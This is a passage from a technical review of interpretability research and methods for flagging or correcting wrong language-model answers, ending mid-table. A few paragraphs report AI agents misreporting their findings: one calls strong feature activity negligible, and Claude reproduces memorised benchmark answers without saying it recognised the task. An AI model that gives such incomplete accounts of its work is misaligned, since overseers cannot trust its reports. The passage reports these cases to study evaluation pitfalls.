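Detection and fuzzing together take about a seventeenth of the time that simulation does, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). Their results have a correlation of 0.61 with those of simulation, so the two approaches will often disagree about which of two labels is better. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes another weakness, which is that cues in the test data let a scoring model do well without using the label. A trial on 49 features found no sign that this changed the ranking of labels, but according to the paper, the trial was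 too small to rule it out.

A label can score perfectly on these tests even if the feature has no effect on the model's answer, because the tests measure only how well the label predicts when the feature is active.

An AI agent can test and revise a feature's label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built such an agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. It writes twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that shouldn't, measures the feature's activity on them, and rewrites the label. In one case, the original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French in such texts.

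Across seven scores, a revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The original label competed against as many as four revised ones, so a revised label would come first up to 80% of the time even if all the labels were equally good. The system can also change a feature's activity to see whether the model's output changes, but this test is optional and doesn't affect the ranking.

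### Agents that look for the right feature

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, did measure the effect on the output. They asked ten AI agents to find the feature, among 131,072 in Gemma-2 9B, that best represented each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text. The agents could write their own test sentences and see which features became active. The researchers compared the agents' choices with features that experts had selected.

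The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for choosing features that were active on the concept and inactive on similar texts, close to the experts' 98.92. The researchers then added each chosen feature to the model's internal activity and measured how far this moved its output towards the concept. On this second test, the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts 57.75. So a feature that reliably accompanies a concept may have little influence on what the model writes.

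Agents sometimes designed good experiments but misread the results. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats, it noticed that one candidate was more active on "Copycat killer" than on sentences about real cats, and rightly rejected it. But in one of its searches for a Portuguese feature, it chose one that was more active on the English translation of a Portuguese sentence (4.50) than on the sentence itself (3.81). Another model, GLM-5.2, chose a feature for clinical symptoms that was highly active on a medical history with no symptoms, and called this activity negligible. Someone who read only the agents' conclusions would have missed both mistakes.

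### Can an agent explain the parts of a circuit?

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent circuits that people had already analysed and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, could see which words an attention head drew on, replace the head's activity with activity from another sentence, and translate the model's intermediate state into likely next words. It ran about 14 such experiments per component over four or five rounds. GPT-5, acting as judge, then tried to match the agent's description to the right one from the original paper.

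The agent did fairly well on six circuits, including the one for naming the recipient. Claude also did fairly well when the researchers gave it a fixed set of results and asked for a description in a single step. Letting the agent design experiments did not consistently improve results on this measure. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the measure.

The published descriptions are not always right. One paper described an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small model, as attending to the previous word. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent graded against that description would lose marks for reporting the head's behavior accurately.

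Claude could also recall one of the answers without running any experiments, listing the heads in the GPT-2 small circuit by layer and number and saying what each group did. During the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so the researchers could easily have missed this prior knowledge. They tested how much it relied on memory by mixing shuffled numbers into the experimental results. Its descriptions stayed about as good until shuffled numbers made up more than 70% of the mix, then became much worse. Memory therefore can't fully explain the quality of the descriptions, although it may have helped when there was less noise.

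Even without these problems, an agent would score well on the test by repeating what people had found. An agent with a perfect score on the recipient task would have reproduced an explanation that misses about 85% of the model's errors.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, and a good analysis should put them in the same group. On a scale from −1 to 1, the groups in the original papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The test checks whether the heads in a group belong together, but the agent could still be wrong about what they do.

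### Models trained to describe their own computations

Instead of sending an agent to experiment on a model, one can train the model to predict the results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran large numbers of experiments on a model and trained a copy of it on the outcomes. The copy learned three tasks:

- describe what activates a feature
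- predict how the original model's answer will change if part of its internal activity comes from another sentence
- predict how the answer will change if someone removes part of the input.

For the last task, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. They picked the option at random, so the hint was usually wrong. The hint changed the model's answer about half the time, and many of these changes must have been failures a developer would want to explain.

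The table shows how often a prediction about Qwen3-8B was entirely right, including both whether the answer changed and what it changed to.

| Model making the prediction | Replacing internal activity (%) | Removing the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Without training, Qwen3-8B described the hint as a factor in only 8.6% of cases. The trained copy also did better than a different model with the same training, which suggests a model has some advantage in describing itself.

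On the first task, another language model compared the new descriptions of Llama's features with existing labels. After training, Llama scored 76.2 out of 100, while copying the label of the most similar known feature scored 58.5. But the existing labels were unreliable, and the trained Llama's descriptions did slightly better than those labels in a simulation test.

The hint predictions are wrong about one time in six. A developer can avoid that risk by deleting the hint and running the model once more. The trained descriptions would save more effort where the experiment takes a lot of work, as with labelling hundreds of thousands of features. Li and colleagues say that people must check these descriptions with more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

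### Is the feature bad, or only its label?

When a feature's label scores badly, the language model that wrote it may have overlooked what the texts that activate the feature have in common, or those texts may have nothing in common. A better label would help only in the first case. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool that helps experts tell these cases apart. It shows labels from three language models, three scores for each label, and the texts that activate the feature. The expert places every feature in one of five categories.

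| Category | What the expert finds | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels fit the texts | Nowhere |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Feature |
| Noisy activation | The texts have nothing in common | Feature |
| Missed syntax | The labels overlook a shared form, such as a word ending | Label |
| Missed context | The labels overlook a shared topic or tone | Label |

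Experts first compare similar features in pairs, then judge whether the labels fit, and finally look for the source of any remaining problem. Comparing pairs can reveal faults that nobody would notice in a single feature. For example, one feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The label for the "state" feature was accurate, but the division between the two features made no sense.

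Three experts each spent about two hours on 16,384 features from Gemma-2 9B. Each assigned between 138 and 168 labels by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. All three sessions ended with about half of the features well explained and 43–46% noisy. If that is right, most of the bad scores came from the features themselves, and rewriting the explanations would achieve little.

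The verdicts on individual features were much less reliable. One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, spent eight hours preparing a reference set of 233 features. On a scale up to 1, the experts' own judgements scored 0.60–0.65 against this set, but the classifier's scored 0.23–0.29. A rule that used only the automatic scores recognised 10% of the noisy features and labelled 58% of them well explained. Each expert's full results, including the classifier's, identified 67–87% of the noisy features.

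The summary of the machine-written labels could mislead the experts too. One read it before looking at the texts and later had to reverse three decisions. The two who studied the texts first did not have this problem.

### What a person still has to check

A circuit diagram or a sensible label can easily pass for a diagnosis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among its risks. Before blaming a component for a failure, a person should check at least four things:

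1. The label also fits new texts, including ones that resemble the concept without belonging to it, like "Copycat killer" for cats.
2. The explanation leads to the same wrong answer that the model gave, on held-out failures as well as on the one that prompted the search.
3. Changing the component in the complete model removes the wrong answer, and an equally large change elsewhere does not.
4. The same change leaves right answers alone.

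The analysis of GPT-2 small largely meets these conditions, but the "snack" experiment used the extended circuit rather than the complete model. A simple further test would give the complete model hundreds of new sentences, each in a "bone" version and a "snack" version, and count the errors that disappear and the new ones that appear. Software can write the sentences and run the model on them, but a person has to think of the comparison and decide whether the difference is large enough to matter.

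If switching off a component leaves the wrong answer in place, the component may still have caused the failure, because it could have backups, as the name movers do.

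## Can explanations show which predictions to distrust or change?

A second, much smaller model can estimate how likely each new answer from a frozen language model is to be wrong, even if no one has found the bug or the component behind it. The language model's owner can then withhold the doubtful answers (selective prediction), pass them to a person, or change them.

The estimates are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers with an estimate of 70% are right. To be useful, they must also separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, a second model that estimates 70% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the owner no way to choose which answers to withhold. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than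 a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

### Withholding and reversing answers

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A second model flags 30 answers as doubtful, and 20 of those are wrong.

| What the owner does with the flagged answers | Right answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 70 of 100 | 70.0 |
| Withholds them | 60 of 70 | 85.7 |
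| Reverses them | 80 of 100 | 80.0 |
| Has a person answer instead, without mistakes | 90 of 100 | 90.0 |

Withholding gives the higher accuracy of the two automatic options, but users get only 60 right answers instead of 70. Reversing produces 20 fixed cases and 10 broken ones. In general, if the second model flags f answers and w of them are wrong, reversal fixes w and breaks f − w:

change in right answers = w − (f − w) = 2w − f

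This is positive only if w is greater than f ÷ 2, so reversal helps only if more than half of the flagged answers are wrong. Withholding flagged answers raises accuracy if they are wrong more often than answers in general, which here means more than 30% of the time. If only 12 of the 30 flagged answers were wrong, withholding them would leave 52 of 70 right (74.3%), but reversing them would leave 64 of 100 right, six fewer than doing nothing.

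With four possible answers, each flagged answer has three possible replacements. Picking one at random would fix only a third of the wrong answers on average and make every right one wrong, so accuracy would improve only if more than three quarters of the flagged answers were wrong.

For yes-or-no questions, accuracy after reversal equals the share of answers that the second model judges correctly. In the example, the second model leaves 60 right answers alone and flags 20 wrong ones, so 80 answers are right after reversal. Many studies report only how often the second model is right, but that figure also shows the accuracy reversal would have achieved.

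### Word attributions as input to a second model

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested whether attributions improve the second model's estimates. They used RoBERTa, trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages, on three new sets of questions. In one, every passage ended with an extra sentence containing a false answer. Another set used text from the web, and the third often required several steps of reasoning. For each question, the method works like this:

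1. LIME, the method from the newsgroup experiment, gives each word an attribution, which takes 2,048 runs of RoBERTa.
2. A program marks each word's part of speech and whether it belongs to the question, the passage or the answer.
3. The program adds up the attributions for each kind of word. One of the 78 totals is for proper nouns in the question.
4. A random forest, which combines the results of many small decision trees, estimates whether the answer is right. Its inputs are these totals, RoBERTa's confidence, the lengths of the passage and answer, and similar features of the words without their attributions.

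The totals for proper nouns were especially useful when the passage contained an extra sentence with a false answer. That sentence usually had the wrong names, so RoBERTa was more likely to be right when the names in the question had strongly influenced its answer.

Ye and Durrett trained each random forest on 500 labelled examples. They also tried two tasks in which a model compares two sentences. The table shows how often the second model correctly judged whether an answer was right, averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

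| Task | Confidence alone (%) | All features except attributions (%) | With attributions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, false answer added | 62.6 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| Questions, text from the web | 67.0 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Questions, several steps | 63.1 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 50.5 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Do these sentences mean the same? | 57.0 | 71.8 | 73.6 |

The middle column includes the model's confidence, so the difference between it and the last column is what the explanation adds. The explanation added 6.7 points where a known trick caused many of the errors, and between 0.8 and 1.8 points elsewhere. For selective prediction, the gain with false answers was considerable. When the second model used attributions, RoBERTa's answers to the quarter of questions with the highest estimates scored 92.3 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answer. The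 top quarter scored 82.9 when the second model had no attributions and 72.4 when the owner ranked questions by confidence alone. All the answers together scored 68.0.

Both sentence tasks have only two possible answers, so the last column also gives the accuracy after reversal. On the first task, reversal would raise accuracy from 50.5% to 75.0%, but 74.0% was possible without any explanation. Most of the benefit came from training a new classifier on 500 labelled examples. Retraining the original model on the same number of examples gave 80.7%, so reversal makes sense mainly for people who cannot retrain the model.

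With 100 labelled examples, the method still beat confidence alone on all three question sets, though by less than a point on two. These results may be slightly optimistic, because Ye and Durrett had chosen the random forest's settings using 500 examples. Second models trained on the web questions also worked on the multi-step questions, and vice versa. A second model trained on the false answers did worse than confidence alone on both of the other sets.

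The method needs 2,048 runs per question, which is expensive when a provider charges for each run. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) repeated the experiment with a model trained to predict attributions directly, and this gave better results than calculating them from about 2,000 runs.

### Similar training examples as a second opinion

Attributions can suggest that an answer is wrong, but they don't provide a better one. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) used similar training examples both to explain an answer and to replace it. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

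The method stores the vector that BERT or RoBERTa computes for every training example. For a new input, it finds the 16 or 64 examples with the closest vectors, and these neighbours serve as the explanation. Each neighbour also votes for its own label, with a weight that shrinks as its distance d grows:

weight = exp(−d ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(−d ÷ T) over all the neighbours

The setting T determines how much more the nearest examples count. If the model's confidence is above a threshold, its answer is kept. Otherwise, the label with the most weight replaces it.

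To check whether the neighbours mattered to the model, the researchers removed the 10% of training examples that came up most often as neighbours and retrained BERT. Accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing random examples. This shows that these examples influence the model overall, but not that particular neighbours caused a particular answer.

The neighbours did help people spot a bug. BERT wrongly predicted that a sentence about a man in a white and orange shirt jumping into the air contradicted the statement that his feet were off the ground. The four nearest training examples all mentioned colours and were all contradictions, and LIME confirmed that BERT was using colour words as a cue. But a vote among these neighbours would have given the same wrong label, so an explanation that exposes a bug may be useless for correcting the answer.

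Replacing low-confidence answers helped most on ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. There, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 44.4% to 47.9% and BERT's from 47.2% to 48.5%. In the other six comparisons, the gain was 0.5 points or less.

The vote changed some answers even where overall accuracy stayed the same. On HANS, which tests whether models rely too much on shared words, BERT became better at recognising when one sentence does not follow from another. For one type of example, its accuracy on these cases rose from 18.2% to 24.6%. But its overall accuracy stayed at 52.4%, so the vote must have introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

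The method needs no new labels to find neighbours, because the training examples are already labelled. But Rajani and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the threshold, including 3,200 examples for ANLI and 10,000 for HANS.

### Sampled agreement and internal probes

The owner of a current language model can estimate how reliable its answers are without using explanations. The easiest way is to ask the model how confident it is. The owner can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, although *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model may give the same wrong answer every time. An owner with access to the network can train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

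These methods are fairly strong baselines. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested them on three models answering psychology questions. A model's confidence, stated once, separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.681, and agreement between eight answers reached 0.725. Combining stated confidence with agreement reached 0.755 using only two answers.

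Probes can do well too, but they miss certain kinds of error. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes on two Qwen3 models solving hard mathematics problems. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models, compared with 0.77–0.78 for a classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work. On the larger model, the probe missed 47% of the wrong answers where another attempt could have succeeded, and 81% of those where one step had ruined a recoverable attempt.

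A probe may be no better than repeated sampling. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe was much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. But when researchers used it to choose among ten attempts at a factual question, it did about as well as taking the most common answer.

### Does an explanation still add anything?

A reasoning model's chain of thought is an explanation that comes with the answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) tested whether grouping answers by their reasoning helps to adjust confidence. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence estimate and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, grouping by topic alone scored 0.127. Grouping by reasoning scored 0.113 when a large Gemma model labelled the reasoning,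 but 0.127, the same as topic alone, when a small Qwen model did. On the factual questions in PopQA, grouping by reasoning alone was worse than grouping by topic with either labelling model.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the structure of a model's reasoning, without its wording, can show whether the answer is right. A language model marked which steps depended on which, and a second model used the resulting graph to estimate whether the answer was right. The researchers used these estimates to choose one of five attempts at each of 600 questions. Single attempts were right 43.2% of the time. Choosing by the graph raised this to 54.5%, and adding the model's uncertainty about its words raised it to 56.1%. The best method without the graph reached 51.6%, about 27 fewer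 right answers than the combination. However, the researchers did not compare these methods with taking the most common of the five answers, which would have taken much less computation, since marking the dependencies among 40 steps may require the language model to compare 780 pairs.

Explanations of what happens inside the network can add more, at least on narrow tasks. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with networks whose features are easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced the output at each reasoning step. A second model then used statistics about these influences to estimate whether the step was right. The table compares this model's AUROC with that of simpler methods.

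| Task | Best score from output probabilities | Best probe | Traced connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| School word problems | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The statistics included the model's output probability, so part of the gain could have been confidence in another form. But without that group of statistics, the AUROC on arithmetic was still 0.90. (Single sparse autoencoder features seem to be much weaker predictors. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), each explained less than 6% of the variation in whether GPT-2 was right, while probes explained over 35%.)

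Even when AUROC is well above 0.5, most flagged steps can be right. In the logic task, only about two in every 1,000 steps were wrong. A threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps would also flag 79% of the right ones, or about 790 per 1,000 steps. Reversing the flagged steps would introduce far more errors than it fixed, and having people check only those steps would save little work. Zhao and colleagues do not recommend the method for everyday use because it takes too much computation. They did not compare it with sampled agreement.

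Some studies lack the comparison needed to show whether the explanation helped. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) had a small Qwen model predict kidney injury in 300 hospital patients. Qwen was right for 68.3% of them and stated a confidence of about 94% for nearly everyone. A second model compared the features that Qwen listed as important with the attributions of XGBoost, a conventional model trained on patient records, and reached an AUROC of 0.710. But the second model also received XGBoost's confidence, and no test shows how well it would have done with that confidence alone. A simpler version gave better-calibrated estimates but had an AUROC of only 0.551.

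The second model correctly identified whether Qwen's prediction was right 77% of the time, so reversing the predictions it judged wrong would raise accuracy from 68.3% to 77%. XGBoost was right for 82.3% of the same patients, so the hospital would do better to use XGBoost's predictions instead.

### The labels people still have to provide

A second model has to learn from answers marked right or wrong. Ye and Durrett used 100 to 500 such answers for each new kind of question, and the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* learned from 10,000 questions. Reusing a second model on new data can be risky. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same new answers in roughly opposite orders, so someone who relied on the wrong probe would withhold good answers and keep bad ones.

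Some newer methods reduce the labelling needed for each model or task, without using attributions. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained a single separate model on questions and responses from several language models, then applied it to thirteen others, including GPT-6 Astra, without further training. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) uses the labelled examples already in a prompt. It checks how well the language model predicts their labels to estimate whether the model's next answer will be right.

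Before reversing the flagged answers, the owner still needs fresh labels to check that more than half of them are wrong. A person has to label only the flagged answers, which in the example means 30 out of 100. Finding 20 wrong answers among those 30 is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if exactly half of all flagged answers were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain 20 or more wrong ones about 5% of the time. With 40 wrong out of 60, that chance falls below 1%.

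## Can explanations in the prompt correct later answers?

A language model computes its output from all the text it is given, so adding a sentence before a question can change the answer without changing the weights. If a model had learned to judge reviews of Friday dinners too negatively, its owner could put "The day of the week doesn't indicate how good a meal is" before every review. A second model that flags doubtful answers can't do as much, because it usually can't supply a better one.

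The sentence would also precede every review that the model already classifies correctly, so it has to change the wrong answers without changing the right ones.

### Patches with a condition

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, attached a condition to each correction. Some Yelp reviewers write that the food was "the bomb", which a classifier may not recognize as praise. A developer could replace "bomb" with "good" in every review, but that would also make "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant" seem positive. The natural language patch for this bug is "If food is described as bomb, then food is good".

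A part of the system called the gate estimates the probability g that the condition is true of a review. Another part, the interpreter, reads the review together with the consequence ("food is good") and gives a new probability that the review is positive. The system then mixes the two predictions:

patched output = g × interpreter's output + (1 − g) × original output

Suppose the original model gives a review of "bomb" tacos a 20% chance of being positive. If the gate assigns a 90% probability that the patch applies and the interpreter gives the review a 95% chance of being positive, the patched output is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%, and the label changes to positive. For the review about a real bomb, a gate value of 5% with the other values unchanged would give 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 20% = 23.75%, and the label would stay negative. With several patches, the system uses only the one with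 the highest gate value.

The model, T5-large, could not use patches at first. The researchers trained it further on artificial reviews built from templates, with invented adjectives such as "wug" and "zubin". These words changed meaning from one example to the next, and only the patch gave their meaning, so the model couldn't succeed by ignoring the patch. Developers can then add, edit and delete patches without training the model again.

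The table compares this method with two simpler ones, with results in percent. The slang reviews contain words such as "bomb", "dope" and "suck", and the control sentences use the same words in their ordinary sense.

| Method | Reviews that mention stars | Slang reviews | Control sentences | Clothing reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.1 | 89.1 | 100.0 | 89.6 |
| Search-and-replace rules | 92.7 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.0 |
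| Patch pasted before the review | 90.8 | 85.2 | 70.1 | 88.3 |
| Patch with gate and interpreter | 94.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 90.1 |

Gated patches improved accuracy by 0.5 to 4.1 points without harming results on the control sentences. Pasting the same patches in front of the reviews gave worse results than using no patch. The model tended to copy the label in the patch whether or not the condition was true. GPT-3, one of the largest models of the time, had the same problem in an informal trial. Current models follow written conditions much better, but control sentences are still a good way to test a hint pasted into the prompt.

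The gate also makes mistakes. Murty and colleagues wrote seven patches for a model that decides whether a text describes two people as married. It often confused having a child with someone and being someone's child. Together, the patches raised the model's F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9 out of 100, but six of the seven lowered the score when used alone, one of them to 49.4. The gate applied single patches far too readily, and only competition between patches limited this. Even with all seven, when the chosen patch changed a wrong answer to a right one, it was relevant in only 72.3% of cases, and in the rest the correction worked although the patch's stated reason didn't apply.

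A patch can replace a lot of labelling. On the reviews that mention stars and on the marriage task, the original model needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patched one. On the slang reviews it needed only 16, but it did worse on the control sentences as it learned from more examples.

### AMPLIFY: hints from a smaller model

Large language models can pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without the extra training that T5 needed. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, added a hint to each example and let software write the hints. Their system, AMPLIFY, was meant to correct GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Computing attributions for models of that size is expensive, and OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to their internals, so the researchers used a much smaller model as a stand-in:

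1. Choose a small model, such as GPT-2 or BERT, and usually train it on the task.
2. Collect labelled examples that the large model gets wrong, and keep those on which the small model is most confidently wrong.
3. Compute which words in each example most influence the small model's score for the right label, and keep the top five.
4. Put the examples into the prompt. Between each question and its right answer, insert a sentence that names the five words as important clues to the answer.

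The ranking in step 2 uses this score:

confidence of the error = small model's probability for the wrong label − its probability for the right label

If GPT-2 gives 80% probability to the wrong label for an example and 10% to the right one, the example scores 0.7, the difference between the two. It enters the prompt before an example with 50% and 40%, which scores 0.1.

The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent. The middle column is for prompts in which people had written out the reasoning for each example.

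| Task | Examples only | Examples with human reasoning | AMPLIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting sarcasm | 75.0 | 69.4 | 91.6 |
| Judging what caused an event | 57.8 | 63.1 | 76.3 |
| Recognising funny changes to names | 69.6 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| Recognising invalid arguments | 51.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| Classifying translation errors | 43.2 | 54.7 | 60.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 75.7 | 75.2 | 77.9 |
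| Tracking coin flips | 52.9 | 61.0 | 65.3 |

AMPLIFY's gain was 16.6 points on sarcasm but only 2.2 on CommonsenseQA. The sarcasm figures fit a test of 36 questions, which would mean that right answers rose from 27 to 33. On school mathematics, AMPLIFY reached 27.4%, compared with 22.7% for plain examples and 43.5% for examples with human reasoning. Its explanations name five words, which is little help with a calculation that takes several steps.

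The hints explain GPT-2's behavior, so they may have nothing to do with why GPT-3.5 failed. GPT-2 was poor at these tasks even after training, correctly answering 47.2% of the sarcasm questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 29.1% of CommonsenseQA. The hints also list clues to an answer that GPT-2 had confidently rejected.

Krishna and colleagues varied each step to see what mattered. The averages below are for GPT-3.5 over all seven tasks.

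| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain examples, no hints | 60.8 |
| Random examples, with hints | 62.0 |
| Examples with the most faithful attributions, with hints | 69.7 |
| Least confident errors, with hints | 69.8 |
| Most confident errors, with hints | 72.7 |

Adding hints to random examples improved results by about one point, and choosing which examples to use added up to ten more. The chosen errors might have worked nearly as well without the hints, but the researchers don't report testing this. Selecting examples for faithfulness worked less well than selecting confident errors, so describing GPT-2 accurately apparently wasn't what made a prompt useful.

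The attribution method made a smaller difference: four methods averaged between 68.6% and 72.5%. Using GPT-2 without training it on the tasks lowered the average to 65.4%. The effect of wording is hard to judge, because adapting the hint to the question about causes raised GPT-3's accuracy from 60.5% to 63.1%, which is one more right answer on a test of about 38 questions.

A follow-up, *Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to isolating the effect of the hints. It used models small enough for attributions to be computed from the models themselves, such as Mistral-7B, and also tested hints from BERT as a stand-in. When the prompt contained examples that Mistral had got wrong, Mistral averaged 51.5% over five tasks without hints and 56.9% with BERT's, in a single run. In another test, with ten runs per task, it averaged 57.5–57.7% with hints based on its own attributions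 and 54.6% with hints that named random words, so naming the right words added about three points.

Hints based on examples that Mistral had already answered correctly worked about as well as hints based on its errors, which casts doubt on whether the hints correct particular mistakes. Hints of any kind barely helped Gemma-2B, a smaller model.

### FLEx: a few explanations that a person has tested

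Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, went back to explanations written by people, but asked for very few of them. The system has to find out which failures are worth explaining and turn the explanations into general advice:

1. The model answers a set of training questions, and software collects its wrong answers.
2. The software represents each question and wrong answer by the model's internal state at the end of the text. It clusters these vectors, much as the systems that describe failure patterns do, and picks the error nearest the centre of each cluster.
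3. A person writes an explanation of that error and adds it after the wrong answer. If the model still doesn't answer correctly, the person rewrites the explanation. After several failed attempts, the person moves on to another error in the same cluster.
4. GPT-4o mini reads the successful explanations, of which there are between 4 and 11, and writes 50 summaries of them.
5. The software chooses one summary and puts it before every new question.

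One of the explained errors concerns 88 dogs in a park. Twelve are running, "half of them" are playing with toys, and a fourth are barking. The model took half and a fourth of the twelve runners and answered that 67 dogs were doing nothing. In the explanation, both fractions apply to all 88 dogs, which leaves 10. Many readers would interpret the question as the model did, so a model may well need to be given the intended meaning.

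To choose among the 50 summaries, the software measures how each one changes the model's internal state. For every explained error, it computes

- the shift caused by the explanation: state with the explanation − state without it
- the shift caused by the summary: state with the summary − state without it.

The cosine of the angle between the two shifts is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score of a summary is

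sum over explained errors of: (size of the error's cluster ÷ size of all clusters) × cosine of the two shifts

The software picks the summary with the highest score. In effect, it looks for one short text that moves the model in the same direction as all the separate explanations, giving more weight to common errors.

Avsian and colleagues tried this on eleven Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. CounterBench contains questions about what would have happened if some cause had been absent, and GSM8K contains school math problems. ReasonIF tests whether a model follows an instruction about its written reasoning, such as using only capital letters. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, over simply asking the model to reason step by step.

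| Method | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEx | 8.7 | 1.5 | 11.8 |
| One similar question that the model had solved | 5.6 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Most common of five answers (self-consistency) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Self-critique | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

On GSM8K, taking the most common of five answers worked better than FLEx. Many arithmetic mistakes are slips that a model doesn't repeat on every attempt, so voting removes them, while general advice does not. Voting doesn't help when the model misreads an instruction every time. It also takes five times as much computation per question, whereas FLEx's summary adds an average of 162 tokens (words or parts of words) to the prompt.

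The most impressive single result is on ReasonIF, where a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters went from 78.3% to 96.3%. The test has 300 questions, so the number of failures fell from 65 to 11:

error reduction = (65 − 11) ÷ 65 = 83%

The same calculation can make a modest gain look large. On GSM8K, this model's accuracy rose by 4.3 points, from 92.1% to 96.4%, which is a 54% reduction in errors. The ReasonIF score also measures only whether the model obeyed the instruction, not whether it solved the problem. One of the explained failures was a solution written in capitals except for the variable d. A model can easily avoid this mistake once the prompt explains that the rule includes mathematical symbols.

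### Self-critique

Avsian and colleagues tested a form of self-critique in which the model answers a question, lists what it would change, and then revises the answer. No person has to write anything, but the same model produces both the answer and the critique, and it gets no new information about what went wrong, so a model that misread "half of them" as half of the runners will probably misread it again.

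The average gains are small, but the scores of some models changed more, in both directions. On ReasonIF, self-critique raised a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 46.3% to 56.7% and lowered the largest Gemma model from 75.0% to 68.7%. With FLEx, these two models scored 67.7% and 76.7%. The person who writes an explanation for FLEx knows the right answer and tests the explanation before anyone relies on it. The model has neither advantage when it criticises an answer to a new question.

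### Which parts of FLEx matter

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of FLEx. The numbers are again average changes in percentage points.

| Version | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 8.7 | 1.5 | 11.8 |
| Errors chosen at random | 3.5 | −5.7 | 2.6 |
| Untested explanations by GPT-4o mini | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Right solutions in place of explanations | 0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
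| Explanations pasted in without a summary | 2.2 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| Summary with the middle score | 2.8 | −0.6 | 5.8 |

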